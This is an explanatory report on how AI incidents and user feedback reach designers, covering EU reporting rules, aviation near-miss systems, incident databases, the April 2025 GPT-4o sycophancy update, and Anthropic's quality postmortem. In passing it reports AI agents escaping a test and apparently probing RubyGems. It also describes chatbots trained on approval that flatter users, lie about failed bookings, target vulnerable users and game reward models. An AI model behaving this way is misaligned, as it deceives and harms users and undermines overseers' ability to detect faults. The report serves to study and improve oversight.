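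It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company, and Hennis took this to be about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the attack on Hugging Face but not the wiki incident. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had also filed no report about RubyGems, a software registry that outside researchers say OpenAI's agents targeted in May. OpenAI said it could not confirm that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws there. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

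These events also raised the question of when the act starts to apply to a model. Some legal experts hold that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that view, the law does not cover an escape that someone stops at the last moment, even though the designers could learn almost as much from it as from a completed one.

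### Near misses in aviation

US aviation has collected reports of near misses from all its airlines since the 1970s, after a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

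The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, funds the system, but the space agency NASA runs it. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports.

Several rules protect the person who reports. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details, and they return the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped as proof of the date. FAA regulations bar the agency from using the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record it, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent, they reported it within ten days and they have had no violation in the past five years. This exemption does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

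NASA's analysts then look for hazards in the reports and alert the FAA, manufacturers, airports or others who can correct them. They also publish a monthly newsletter for pilots and add reports to a public database. A pilot at one airline can therefore learn from a mistake at another. The analysts can't order anyone to change a design, though, so a report may not lead to a decision. The reports also can't show how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary.

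AI has no widely adopted equivalent, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The aviation system would be hard to copy directly because a pilot who nearly hits a mountain knows it, while the dispatcher who accepts a wrong rank may never find out unless someone compares the rank with the hospital's diagnosis.

The protection would also have to work differently. In aviation it protects a person who fears losing a licence, but under the AI Act the reporter is usually a company that fears fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Under the code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that is much weaker than a promise not to punish. The Commission receives the reports on general-purpose models and can also fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as Hennis notes. In aviation, the regulator that can punish does not run the reporting system.

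### Databases and forms that do not match

Journalists and members of the public also report incidents, and several organisations collect these cases in public databases, though they define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes alleged "near harm", and the AIAAIC Repository counts events that could have caused harm. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), searches the news for events in which an AI system led to actual harm. A car that swerves just in time to avoid a crash might therefore appear in the first two but not in the third.

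Totals from these databases differ partly because the databases define incidents differently. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled how to count a recurring fault. If the ambulance software fails 40 callers, this could count as one incident or 40. Databases that rely on news reports will also probably miss any incident that no journalist hears of.

The databases also classify incidents differently, some by the cause of the failure and others by the harm. This is less of a problem, because a researcher may need both. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to all its entries.

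Official report forms have similar gaps. Sidhu and colleagues compared the Commission's draft form with proposals from the OECD and from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The Commission's form has a question about harm to users. In the ambulance case, the user is the dispatcher. The woman who died is an affected person who never used the software, so a provider that took the question literally could enter zero. The OECD's version covers more groups, including children and businesses.

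The question about the end date could refer to the day the harm stopped or the day the provider fixed the system, and the difference matters for the loop delay. The ambulance service might switch the software off months before the provider releases a working correction. Researchers therefore could not tell from the forms how quickly providers correct their systems.

### How many incidents go unreported

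Nobody knows how many AI incidents occur, so nobody can calculate what share of them people report. The available studies measure narrower things.

Sidhu and colleagues cite a study by Yan and colleagues (2025) of incidents in cloud services that run generative AI, which found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Automated monitors therefore reported at most 61.7% of the detected incidents, and their share of all incidents must be lower because some go undetected. Cloud operators also tend to record technical faults such as outages. Their monitors would probably catch even fewer harms to people, because a system can produce unfair rankings while its servers work normally.

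Mandatory reporting has a longer history for medical devices. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in a database. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) described a problem that AI might have contributed to. Another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to decide, so designers could learn little from them.

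*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the same database's coverage of about 950 AI devices the FDA approved between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for most of the reports. The researchers concluded that the system is inadequate for judging the safety of such devices, partly because it was built to record breakages and injuries and does not capture problems such as drift. If a device gradually misses more patients, there is no obvious event to report. The lack of reports about most devices could mean that they are safe, that hospitals rarely use them or that nobody notices their errors, and it is impossible to tell which from the database.

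Research on medicines gives an idea of how large the gap can be. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reports authorities received with the number of harmful reactions that more intensive methods found or predicted. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported. Among studies of particular serious reactions, the median was still 85%.

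These percentages should not be applied to AI, because many of the reports in the review came from doctors who could choose whether to send them, whereas Article 73 binds companies by law. But doctors know that medicines have side effects and have had a reporting system for decades. A dispatcher has less reason to suspect the software and may not know where to send a report, so the provider may never learn of an incident that the law would require it to report.

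### Would wider duties swamp the authorities?

One response to so much underreporting is to require more reports. Researchers at CSET have proposed mandatory reporting of all AI incidents and near misses, whatever their severity. The main objection, from Sidhu and colleagues, is that wider duties burden both companies and authorities, especially if officials have to read each report themselves. Officials could then miss a warning about a fatal fault among thousands of trivial reports.

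Staff numbers support this point. The AI Office employs around 125 people, which Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the act, considers far too few (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Reports on most high-risk systems will go to national authorities instead, but the staff they need will also depend on how many reports they receive. The US aviation system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. If an official needed two hours for each, this would take about 125 people working full time, as many as the entire AI Office employs.

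NASA copes with the reports by having analysts screen them for urgent hazards and process only some of them in full. Supporters of wider AI reporting could propose a similar system, with near misses going to a separate body. The regulator would then receive only serious incidents and the hazards picked out by that body's analysts. The body would still need money and expert staff.

Better forms could also reduce the work. Sidhu and colleagues propose a short first report that asks only for what the reporter can reasonably know and lets them mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. Software could then group similar reports before an official reads them. The code of practice already lets providers combine similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. Nobody has yet tested the proposed form on real incidents, so we don't know how much time it would save.

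Authorities can also ask for information instead of waiting for reports. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models, some of them about safety, security and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Officials can aim such requests at a known risk, which takes less work than processing a large number of reports. But officials have to know what to ask about, and in the wiki and RubyGems cases outside researchers brought the events to public attention.

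The objection is strongest against a rule that makes companies report every minor fault to an understaffed regulator in free text. It is much weaker against a two-level system, where serious incidents go to the regulator and near misses go to a body that can sort them. Aviation has run such a system for 50 years, though its reporters are trained and usually know when something has nearly gone wrong. Many of the reports the FDA already receives contain too little detail for anyone to find the cause, so the number of reports is not the only problem.

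## Reports from users, affected people and outside researchers

Laws that require reports of serious harm leave out most of what goes wrong with an AI system. A misleading answer or an unfair rejection will rarely meet the legal threshold. The people who receive one may still notice the problem, and designers can learn from their reports before anyone is badly hurt.

### Four signals and what designers can learn from them

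Suppose an employer ranks job applicants with software that gives low ranks to people with gaps in their employment history. A recruiter, who is the user, gives the shortlist a thumbs up. One rejected applicant sends an angry email. Another formally asks the employer to reconsider, explaining that she stopped work for two years to care for her father. A university researcher submits pairs of invented applications that differ only in the gap, and shows the provider that the gap alone lowers a candidate's rank by 30 places.

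| Signal | What a designer can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Whether users liked an output, across very many outputs | Why they liked it, and whether it was correct or fair |
| Complaint | What went wrong in the sender's own words, including problems nobody thought to measure | How common the problem is, and whether the system caused it |
| Formal challenge to a decision | Facts and reasons that the decision left out | Whether other decisions have the same fault |
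| Flaw report by an outside researcher | How to reproduce a fault | How often it occurs in ordinary use |

Ratings are plentiful and take little effort to give. A formal challenge takes more effort, but it usually obliges someone to answer. EU data protection law gives people a right to contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing, though it doesn't set a procedure. Even a successful challenge may never reach the designers. For example, if an employer interviews a carer who contested a low rank from a hiring system but doesn't tell the system's provider, the next carer will get the same low rank.

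### People whose reports never arrive

The recruiter sees only the shortlist, so she can't rate the decision to leave someone off it. Many rejected applicants don't know that software ranked them, because the rejection letter looks the same either way. Others know but lack the time or the language to object, or fear that the employer will remember them as difficult. Those who do object may have little information to support their case. Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* points to technical complexity and claims of trade secrecy as barriers to outside scrutiny.

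Some people stay silent because the harmful output pleased them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in data from users who had submitted feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs up more often than average.

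Some users who had sent personal messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Users usually rate a response too early for the rating to reflect such regret. The study by Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, and they acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

### Ratings as a training signal

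A provider can use ratings to monitor a chatbot or to train it. Training often begins with a reward model, a separate model that predicts how well people would rate a reply. The chatbot then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Nobody has to read the replies during this process, so a bias in the ratings can pass into the chatbot unchecked.

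One such bias favours sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that a reward model can learn to give higher scores to replies that mirror the user's views. Training then amplifies agreement regardless of accuracy. Larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what the user believes.

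Providers usually combine several signals. In a simple case with two, the total reward is

R = (1 − w) × r(main) + w × r(user)

where w is the weight given to user ratings. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and the user signal scores the flattering one 0.3 higher. Flattery then earns the greater total reward whenever w is above 0.4. At a weight of 0.35 the chatbot still learns to be honest, but at 0.45 it learns to flatter.

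Engineers at Meta have been cautious about using user reactions in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The engineers trained models to predict five user reactions, but the reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering, so the main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. The engineers used only two of the reactions, a thumbs up and continuing the conversation within ten minutes, to help select training examples. They regard the use of such reactions in reinforcement learning as an open question.

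### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to its maker, OpenAI. The company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an exchange reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

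In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a more detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

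Before the release, some expert testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly identified sycophancy and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its release process included no test for it.

The tests OpenAI did have showed good results, as did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version and the company looked at their ratings and usage. OpenAI weighed these results against the testers' impressions and went ahead with the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor basis for that decision because it partly measured users' approval, which the update had partly trained the model to win.

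By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Both steps were interim measures that limited the harm within about five days of the first release, while the company was still working out what had gone wrong.

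OpenAI also committed itself to changes in how it releases models:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Testers' impressions carry more weight, and some updates first go to volunteers.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

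In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account includes measurements of sycophancy before and after the rollback, so outsiders can't use them to check how well the correction worked.

### What a model can learn from approval

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot to maximise user approval. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down after each round of conversations. An algorithm that can learn from single ratings then updated the chatbot before the next round. The experiment used about 128,000 different opening prompts in four settings.

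| Setting | What tended to raise ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking travel with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
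| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful replies. The chatbot learned to identify these users from clues in their background and encouraged harmful wishes only in them.

Average ratings would hardly reveal this. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and approve of 90% of harmful replies and 40% of sound ones, while everyone else approves of 40% of harmful replies and 90% of sound ones. A chatbot that treats everyone well gets 89% approval, one that harms everyone gets 41%, and one that harms only the vulnerable users gets 90%. Training would favour the targeted harm, but the provider would see approval rise by just one percentage point, which would look like a slight improvement.

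Standard tests missed much of the harm too. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and any difference disappeared when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples, even until they made up 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to steer users away from making one, which is harder to detect.

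The experiment can't measure how many real people would give such ratings, since the simulated users were designed to reward harm. Williams and colleagues admit that the setting with advice on harmful actions was unrealistic, but they argue that even a very small minority of users would be enough. They also found similar effects in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Evidence from real products has since supported part of this reply. The ratings of Claude show that some people approve of conversations that could harm them, but they don't show that training on this approval would make a model target those people. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) cites Han and colleagues (2025), who trained a reward model to predict positive reactions in a live product. They reported a gain in tests with real users, but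 also pressure towards reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The 2026 paper's method instead predicts several behaviours over different periods, so engineers can see which one a model is exploiting.

Meta's engineers had a milder form of the problem with the 12th version of their chatbot. According to a reward model based on user traffic, it won 70.7% of comparisons, compared with 50–65% for a typical successful version. By a measure based on internal conversations, it won only 43.7%. In a week-long test, real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had also started to use far more emojis.

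Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two measures, as a warning. This protects them from a reward model that misjudges engagement, but it protects them less well when people engage more with something bad for them, because the live test would count that as a success.

### Complaints that were right but looked like noise

Users can also notice a fault before the provider does. In early August 2025, some began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company could not at first tell these reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults.

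| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from the model Sonnet 4 | First released on 4 September, complete by 18 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| A software change exposed a bug in a compiler | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out | Rollback on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

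The routing fault affected only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. If users gave a thumbs down to 1% of normal answers and 5% of faulty ones, the fault would raise the expected number of thumbs down among 100,000 daily answers from 1,000 to 1,032. Chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 31, so nobody could detect the fault from one day's count. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. In the same example, that share would produce 1,640 thumbs down a day, an increase far too large to be mistaken for chance.

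Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a change that had seemed standard. The reports were also contradictory. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, while others saw no problem. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms. The company's own tests didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

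Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. The thumbs-down button gives them both evidence and the user's opinion, but they may get neither from users who complain on social media or quietly leave. Wider access would speed up diagnosis, but it would expose the private conversations of people who never agreed to share them.

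Complaints became easier to use once Anthropic's engineers knew what to look for. After finding the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5, they noticed user reports about Opus 3 that fitted the same cause. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes and taken steps to address each.

The loop delay for the routing fault was 30 to 44 days, depending on the platform. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also promised tools for investigating complaints without giving up privacy.

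### Challenges as a source of moral reasons

An engineer who hears about Thai characters in an English answer knows at once that something is broken. The rejected carer's objection is different, because the software may have worked exactly as its designers intended. She is telling them that they overlooked something. *How to gain control and influence algorithms* (Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024) argues that designers need such challenges because they can't identify every relevant moral reason in advance.

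Their argument starts from the frame problem, the old puzzle of how a machine can know which facts matter to an action without checking all of them. They illustrate it with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its makers build another robot to consider every consequence of its actions, but it is still working through irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes. Designers face the same difficulty with moral reasons, because they can't list them all and a short list will leave some out.

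Consulting people during design reveals only what those people consider relevant at the time. Others may later use the system, or conditions may change. For example, children use recommender systems designed mainly for adults, and a navigation system once directed drivers through California wildfires on a normally sensible route that had become dangerous.

A challenge makes the conflict visible even if nobody had foreseen the reason behind it. Kuilman and colleagues suggest that designers then look for the cause in three places:

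- *The context.* The data may leave out something important. The hiring software knows that the carer had a gap but not why.
- *The goal.* The system may be optimising for the wrong thing, such as an unbroken career when the employer wants people who work well.
- *Salience.* The model may be unable to pick up the pattern that matters, even if the data contain it.

They argue that people should make this diagnosis because software that updated itself after each challenge would face the frame problem again. They also want designers to record the conflict and their response, so that whoever inherits the system knows why it works as it does. Above all, a challenge has to lead to a change in the system when one is needed. This supports the tracking condition, because designers can hardly build a system to respond to a reason they don't know about.

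The weakness of these reports is that they depend on who complains. Kuilman and colleagues say that everyone a system affects needs to be able to contest its design, but people who have that right may not use it. Suppose the hiring software wrongly rejects 100 carers and 100 people with foreign qualifications in a year. If 40% of the carers know about the software and 10% of those object, the employer gets about four challenges from them. If only 10% of the people with foreign qualifications know about it and 2% of those object, there is an 82% chance that the employer gets no challenges from them.

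A designer who relied only on challenges would learn about the carers and could easily conclude that foreign qualifications caused no trouble. The correction might even make matters worse for the silent group, because if the employer interviews a fixed number of people, each carer who moves up the list pushes someone else down.

A challenge also proves only that someone objects, so the designers still have to judge whether the objection is sound. People who are good at arguing may win more often than they should. The paper is a philosophical argument and does not test whether designers who receive challenges build better systems. Its claim that challenges can reveal missing reasons is convincing, but reasons may also be missing when nobody objects. The employer could find more of these missing reasons by telling every applicant about the software, reviewing a sample of uncontested rejections,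 and asking organisations that represent migrants what they have seen.

### Flaw reports from outside researchers

Outside researchers can look for faults that the people affected don't know about. The researcher who submitted invented job applications didn't need a rejected applicant to come forward. This work depends on the researchers' access to the system and on what the provider does with their findings. In its postmortem, for example, Anthropic invites researchers to email their own methods for testing the quality of its models.

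Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose something more systematic for general-purpose AI, modelled on the way software companies handle security flaws. They recommend three measures:

1. *Standard flaw reports and rules of engagement.* A common format would make it easier for a provider to reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. The rules would tell researchers what kinds of testing are acceptable.
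2. *Broad disclosure programmes with legal protection.* Many software companies pay outsiders who find security holes. AI providers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
3. *Shared infrastructure.* A coordinating system would pass each report to everyone whom the flaw may concern.

Shared infrastructure matters because some flaws, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards), carry over from one company's models to another's. If a researcher tells only one provider about such a flaw, the others may stay exposed.

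Wider programmes would also bring in mistaken or trivial reports, which someone has to check. A software engineer can often confirm a security hole by repeating the attack, but a chatbot may give a harmful answer once and a harmless one the next time. For flaws like this, a standard report would need to include how many times the researcher tried and how often the model failed. Unfair treatment is even harder to confirm, because the provider and the researcher may disagree about what counts as unfair.

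Legal protection addresses researchers' fear of being sued, but it doesn't give them access to systems closed to the public. The test with invented job applications worked because anyone could apply. A researcher can't run the same test on software that a hospital or a court uses internally, so disclosure programmes will do least for the people those systems are used to assess.

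## From a reported problem to a changed design

When a provider accepts a flaw report, the flawed system is still in use. Before a corrected version can replace it, people have to agree on how urgent the problem is, what causes it and what to change. Then they have to find out whether the change works outside the laboratory.

### Six decisions and who makes them

In the ambulance example, the software gave a woman's heart attack a low priority because she described nausea and back pain. The provider receives the report of her death along with 200 others, about problems ranging from misspelt street names to slow screens.

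A safety manager at the provider sorts the reports by how often each problem is likely to occur and how much harm it could do, even if it has done none yet. She also has to consider whether callers need temporary protection while the problem is being fixed. The ambulance service can often provide this faster than the provider, for example by having a nurse listen to every call that the software ranks low.

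Engineers then look for the cause by replaying the recorded call through the version that ranked it and changing one thing at a time. If the rank rises when they replace "nausea" with "chest pain", the wording matters. If the previous version ranks the original call correctly, an update introduced the fault. Engineers can find the technical cause this way, but not why nobody tried such a call before release or why the dispatcher accepted the rank. To answer those questions, the provider needs the ambulance service's help and someone with the authority to examine colleagues' work.

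Knowing the cause still leaves a choice of corrections, and they fall to different people.

| What to change | Possible correction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Retrain it with more heart-attack calls that don't mention chest pain | Provider's head of engineering |
| Interface | Show the dispatcher which symptoms led to the rank, and let her raise it with one key | Provider's product manager, after trials with dispatchers |
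| Permitted use | Stop ranking calls about nausea or back pain | Provider, or the ambulance service for its own calls |
| Staffing | Have a nurse check low-ranked calls permanently | Managers of the ambulance service |
| Goal | Accept more unnecessary ambulance trips in order to miss fewer heart attacks | Medical director of the ambulance service, with the public body that funds it |

The provider can retrain the model without asking anyone, but a nurse costs the ambulance service money every night. Both organisations may therefore favour retraining even when a nurse would protect callers better.

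The engineers who wrote the correction shouldn't decide whether it is good enough. A separate team tests the new version on the failed call, on similar calls, and on a large set of past calls that the old version ranked correctly, because retraining can make a model worse at something it used to do well. The provider's head of safety then approves or rejects the release.

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first, and others get it only if the results are good enough. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) describe such a process in *AI Application Operations*, based on workshops with companies and public agencies. Teams set thresholds before each stage and continue only if the system meets them. Jönsson and colleagues treat these thresholds as provisional and give the most weight to evidence from real use. For the ambulance software, the head of safety and the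 ambulance service should decide together when to move to the next stage.

A first stage can easily be too small. If a fault affects a share p of all calls, the chance of seeing it at least once in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in one call in 1,000, it has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in a stage of 500 calls. The provider would need about 3,000 calls for a 95% chance, and even then someone would have to recognise that the rank was wrong.

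Finally, the ambulance service and the provider check whether the problem has gone. Suppose the old version wrongly gave a low rank to an average of five urgent calls a month, and people reported one in ten of these errors. Even if the correction did nothing, there would be a 61% chance of a month without reports. Six months without reports would be fairly good evidence that the correction worked, since the chance of that would be only 5% if it had done nothing. If the ambulance service instead compared every rank with the hospital's diagnosis, it would find all the errors, and one month without any would be enough.

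Someone has to assign these decisions before a problem arises. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) give outside assessors a matrix of each group's responsibilities at each stage of a system's life. They tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing tool, and interviewed six experts. This is early evidence that assessors can use the method to find problems, but not that it speeds up corrections.

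Large organisations can leave such decisions without a clear owner. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an invented AI programme through the US Defense Department's rules for buying software. The core rules gave little or no direction on what should trigger retraining or how to manage drift. Other documents filled some of the gaps, but programme offices still had to rely on their own interpretations. Lugo and Davis analysed documents, so their study can't show how real programme offices cope.

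### Correcting an error or revising the goal

Four of the five corrections in the table keep the ambulance service's existing balance between missed emergencies and unnecessary trips. Changing that balance is a different kind of decision. Chris Argyris, an American scholar of organisations, drew the distinction in *Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977). In single-loop learning, people correct an error but keep the goals and policies behind their work. In double-loop learning, they also question those goals and policies. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat, which keeps a room at 68 °F but can't examine whether that is the right setting.

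Anthropic engaged in single-loop learning when it fixed the faults that put Thai characters into English answers. The engineers only had to make the system produce good answers again, and nobody had to reconsider what a good answer was.

One example of double-loop learning involves software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the software predicted future medical costs well for both Black and white patients. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Better cost predictions would not have solved this. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and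 costs, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

The line between the two kinds of learning is not always clear. One could say that the goal had always been to help the sickest patients, and that costs were a bad measure of illness. A practical test is whether the provider's existing measures would show the correction as an improvement. Measuring the accuracy of cost predictions would not have shown that finding sicker patients was an improvement, so someone had to question the measure itself. The distinction matters for the tracking condition because a provider can correct every error it measures and still have a system that responds to the wrong reasons.

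Argyris thought that organisations discourage double-loop learning because it exposes the people who chose the goals. He described a company that lost more than $100 million on a product. At least five people, including three plant managers, had known it was a failure six years before the company stopped making it. An engineer who receives complaints about an AI system may similarly be able to correct the model but not to tell senior managers that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

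### Does exposure lead to change?

Outsiders can put pressure on a provider by publicizing a fault in its system. The best-known early evidence is about software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* named three companies whose products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' products in August 2018, along with those of two other companies, on the same photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries.

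| Company | In the first study? | Errors for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | The same, August 2018 | Errors for all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies had improved most for the group with the worst results. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, still had high error rates more than a year after the first test. This suggests that companies respond to being named and are slower to learn from tests that name their competitors.

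The comparison has gaps, however. Nobody measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. The named companies may also have tuned their products to photographs like those in the test. If so, the gains would be smaller on other photographs.

The companies' corrections were single-loop learning, since the companies made the software's guesses more accurate without asking whether it should guess gender at all. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw gender guessing, along with functions that inferred age and emotional states.

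Most AI harms receive no such follow-up test. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database, focusing on cases where the database recorded a public response. They found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Whether and how anyone responded depended heavily on who built the technology, who was harmed and how severe the harm was.

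That is discouraging for people who rely on publicity to protect them. A rejected job applicant may attract less attention than the victim of a car crash, even if the hiring software makes the same error in thousands of cases. The study can't show how often providers corrected their systems, because its data come from news coverage. A company may publicly apologise and change nothing, or release a correction that no journalist notices. In *Actionable Auditing*, by contrast, the researchers could repeat the measurement and see whether the software had changed.

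### Changes that need no new approval

Where the law requires approval or a formal assessment before a system goes into use, every revision raises the question of whether the old approval still holds. Requiring a full review of every update keeps known faults in use for longer, but requiring none could let a provider gradually turn an approved system into one that nobody has examined. Change control is the set of rules on which changes an organisation may make and who has to agree to them.

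In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the FDA for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in advance. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, completed in December 2024, recommends that the plan have three parts:

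- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, tests with pass marks, and the release of updates;
- an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The provider of the hospital alert could have a plan to retrain the model every three months on recent patient records. Its protocol might require each new version to catch at least 90% of worsening patients in every age group without raising more false alarms. If a version passed, the provider could release it without a new submission to the FDA. The plan would not cover the release of a version that failed. The FDA thus judges the procedure once, and the provider decides on each update.

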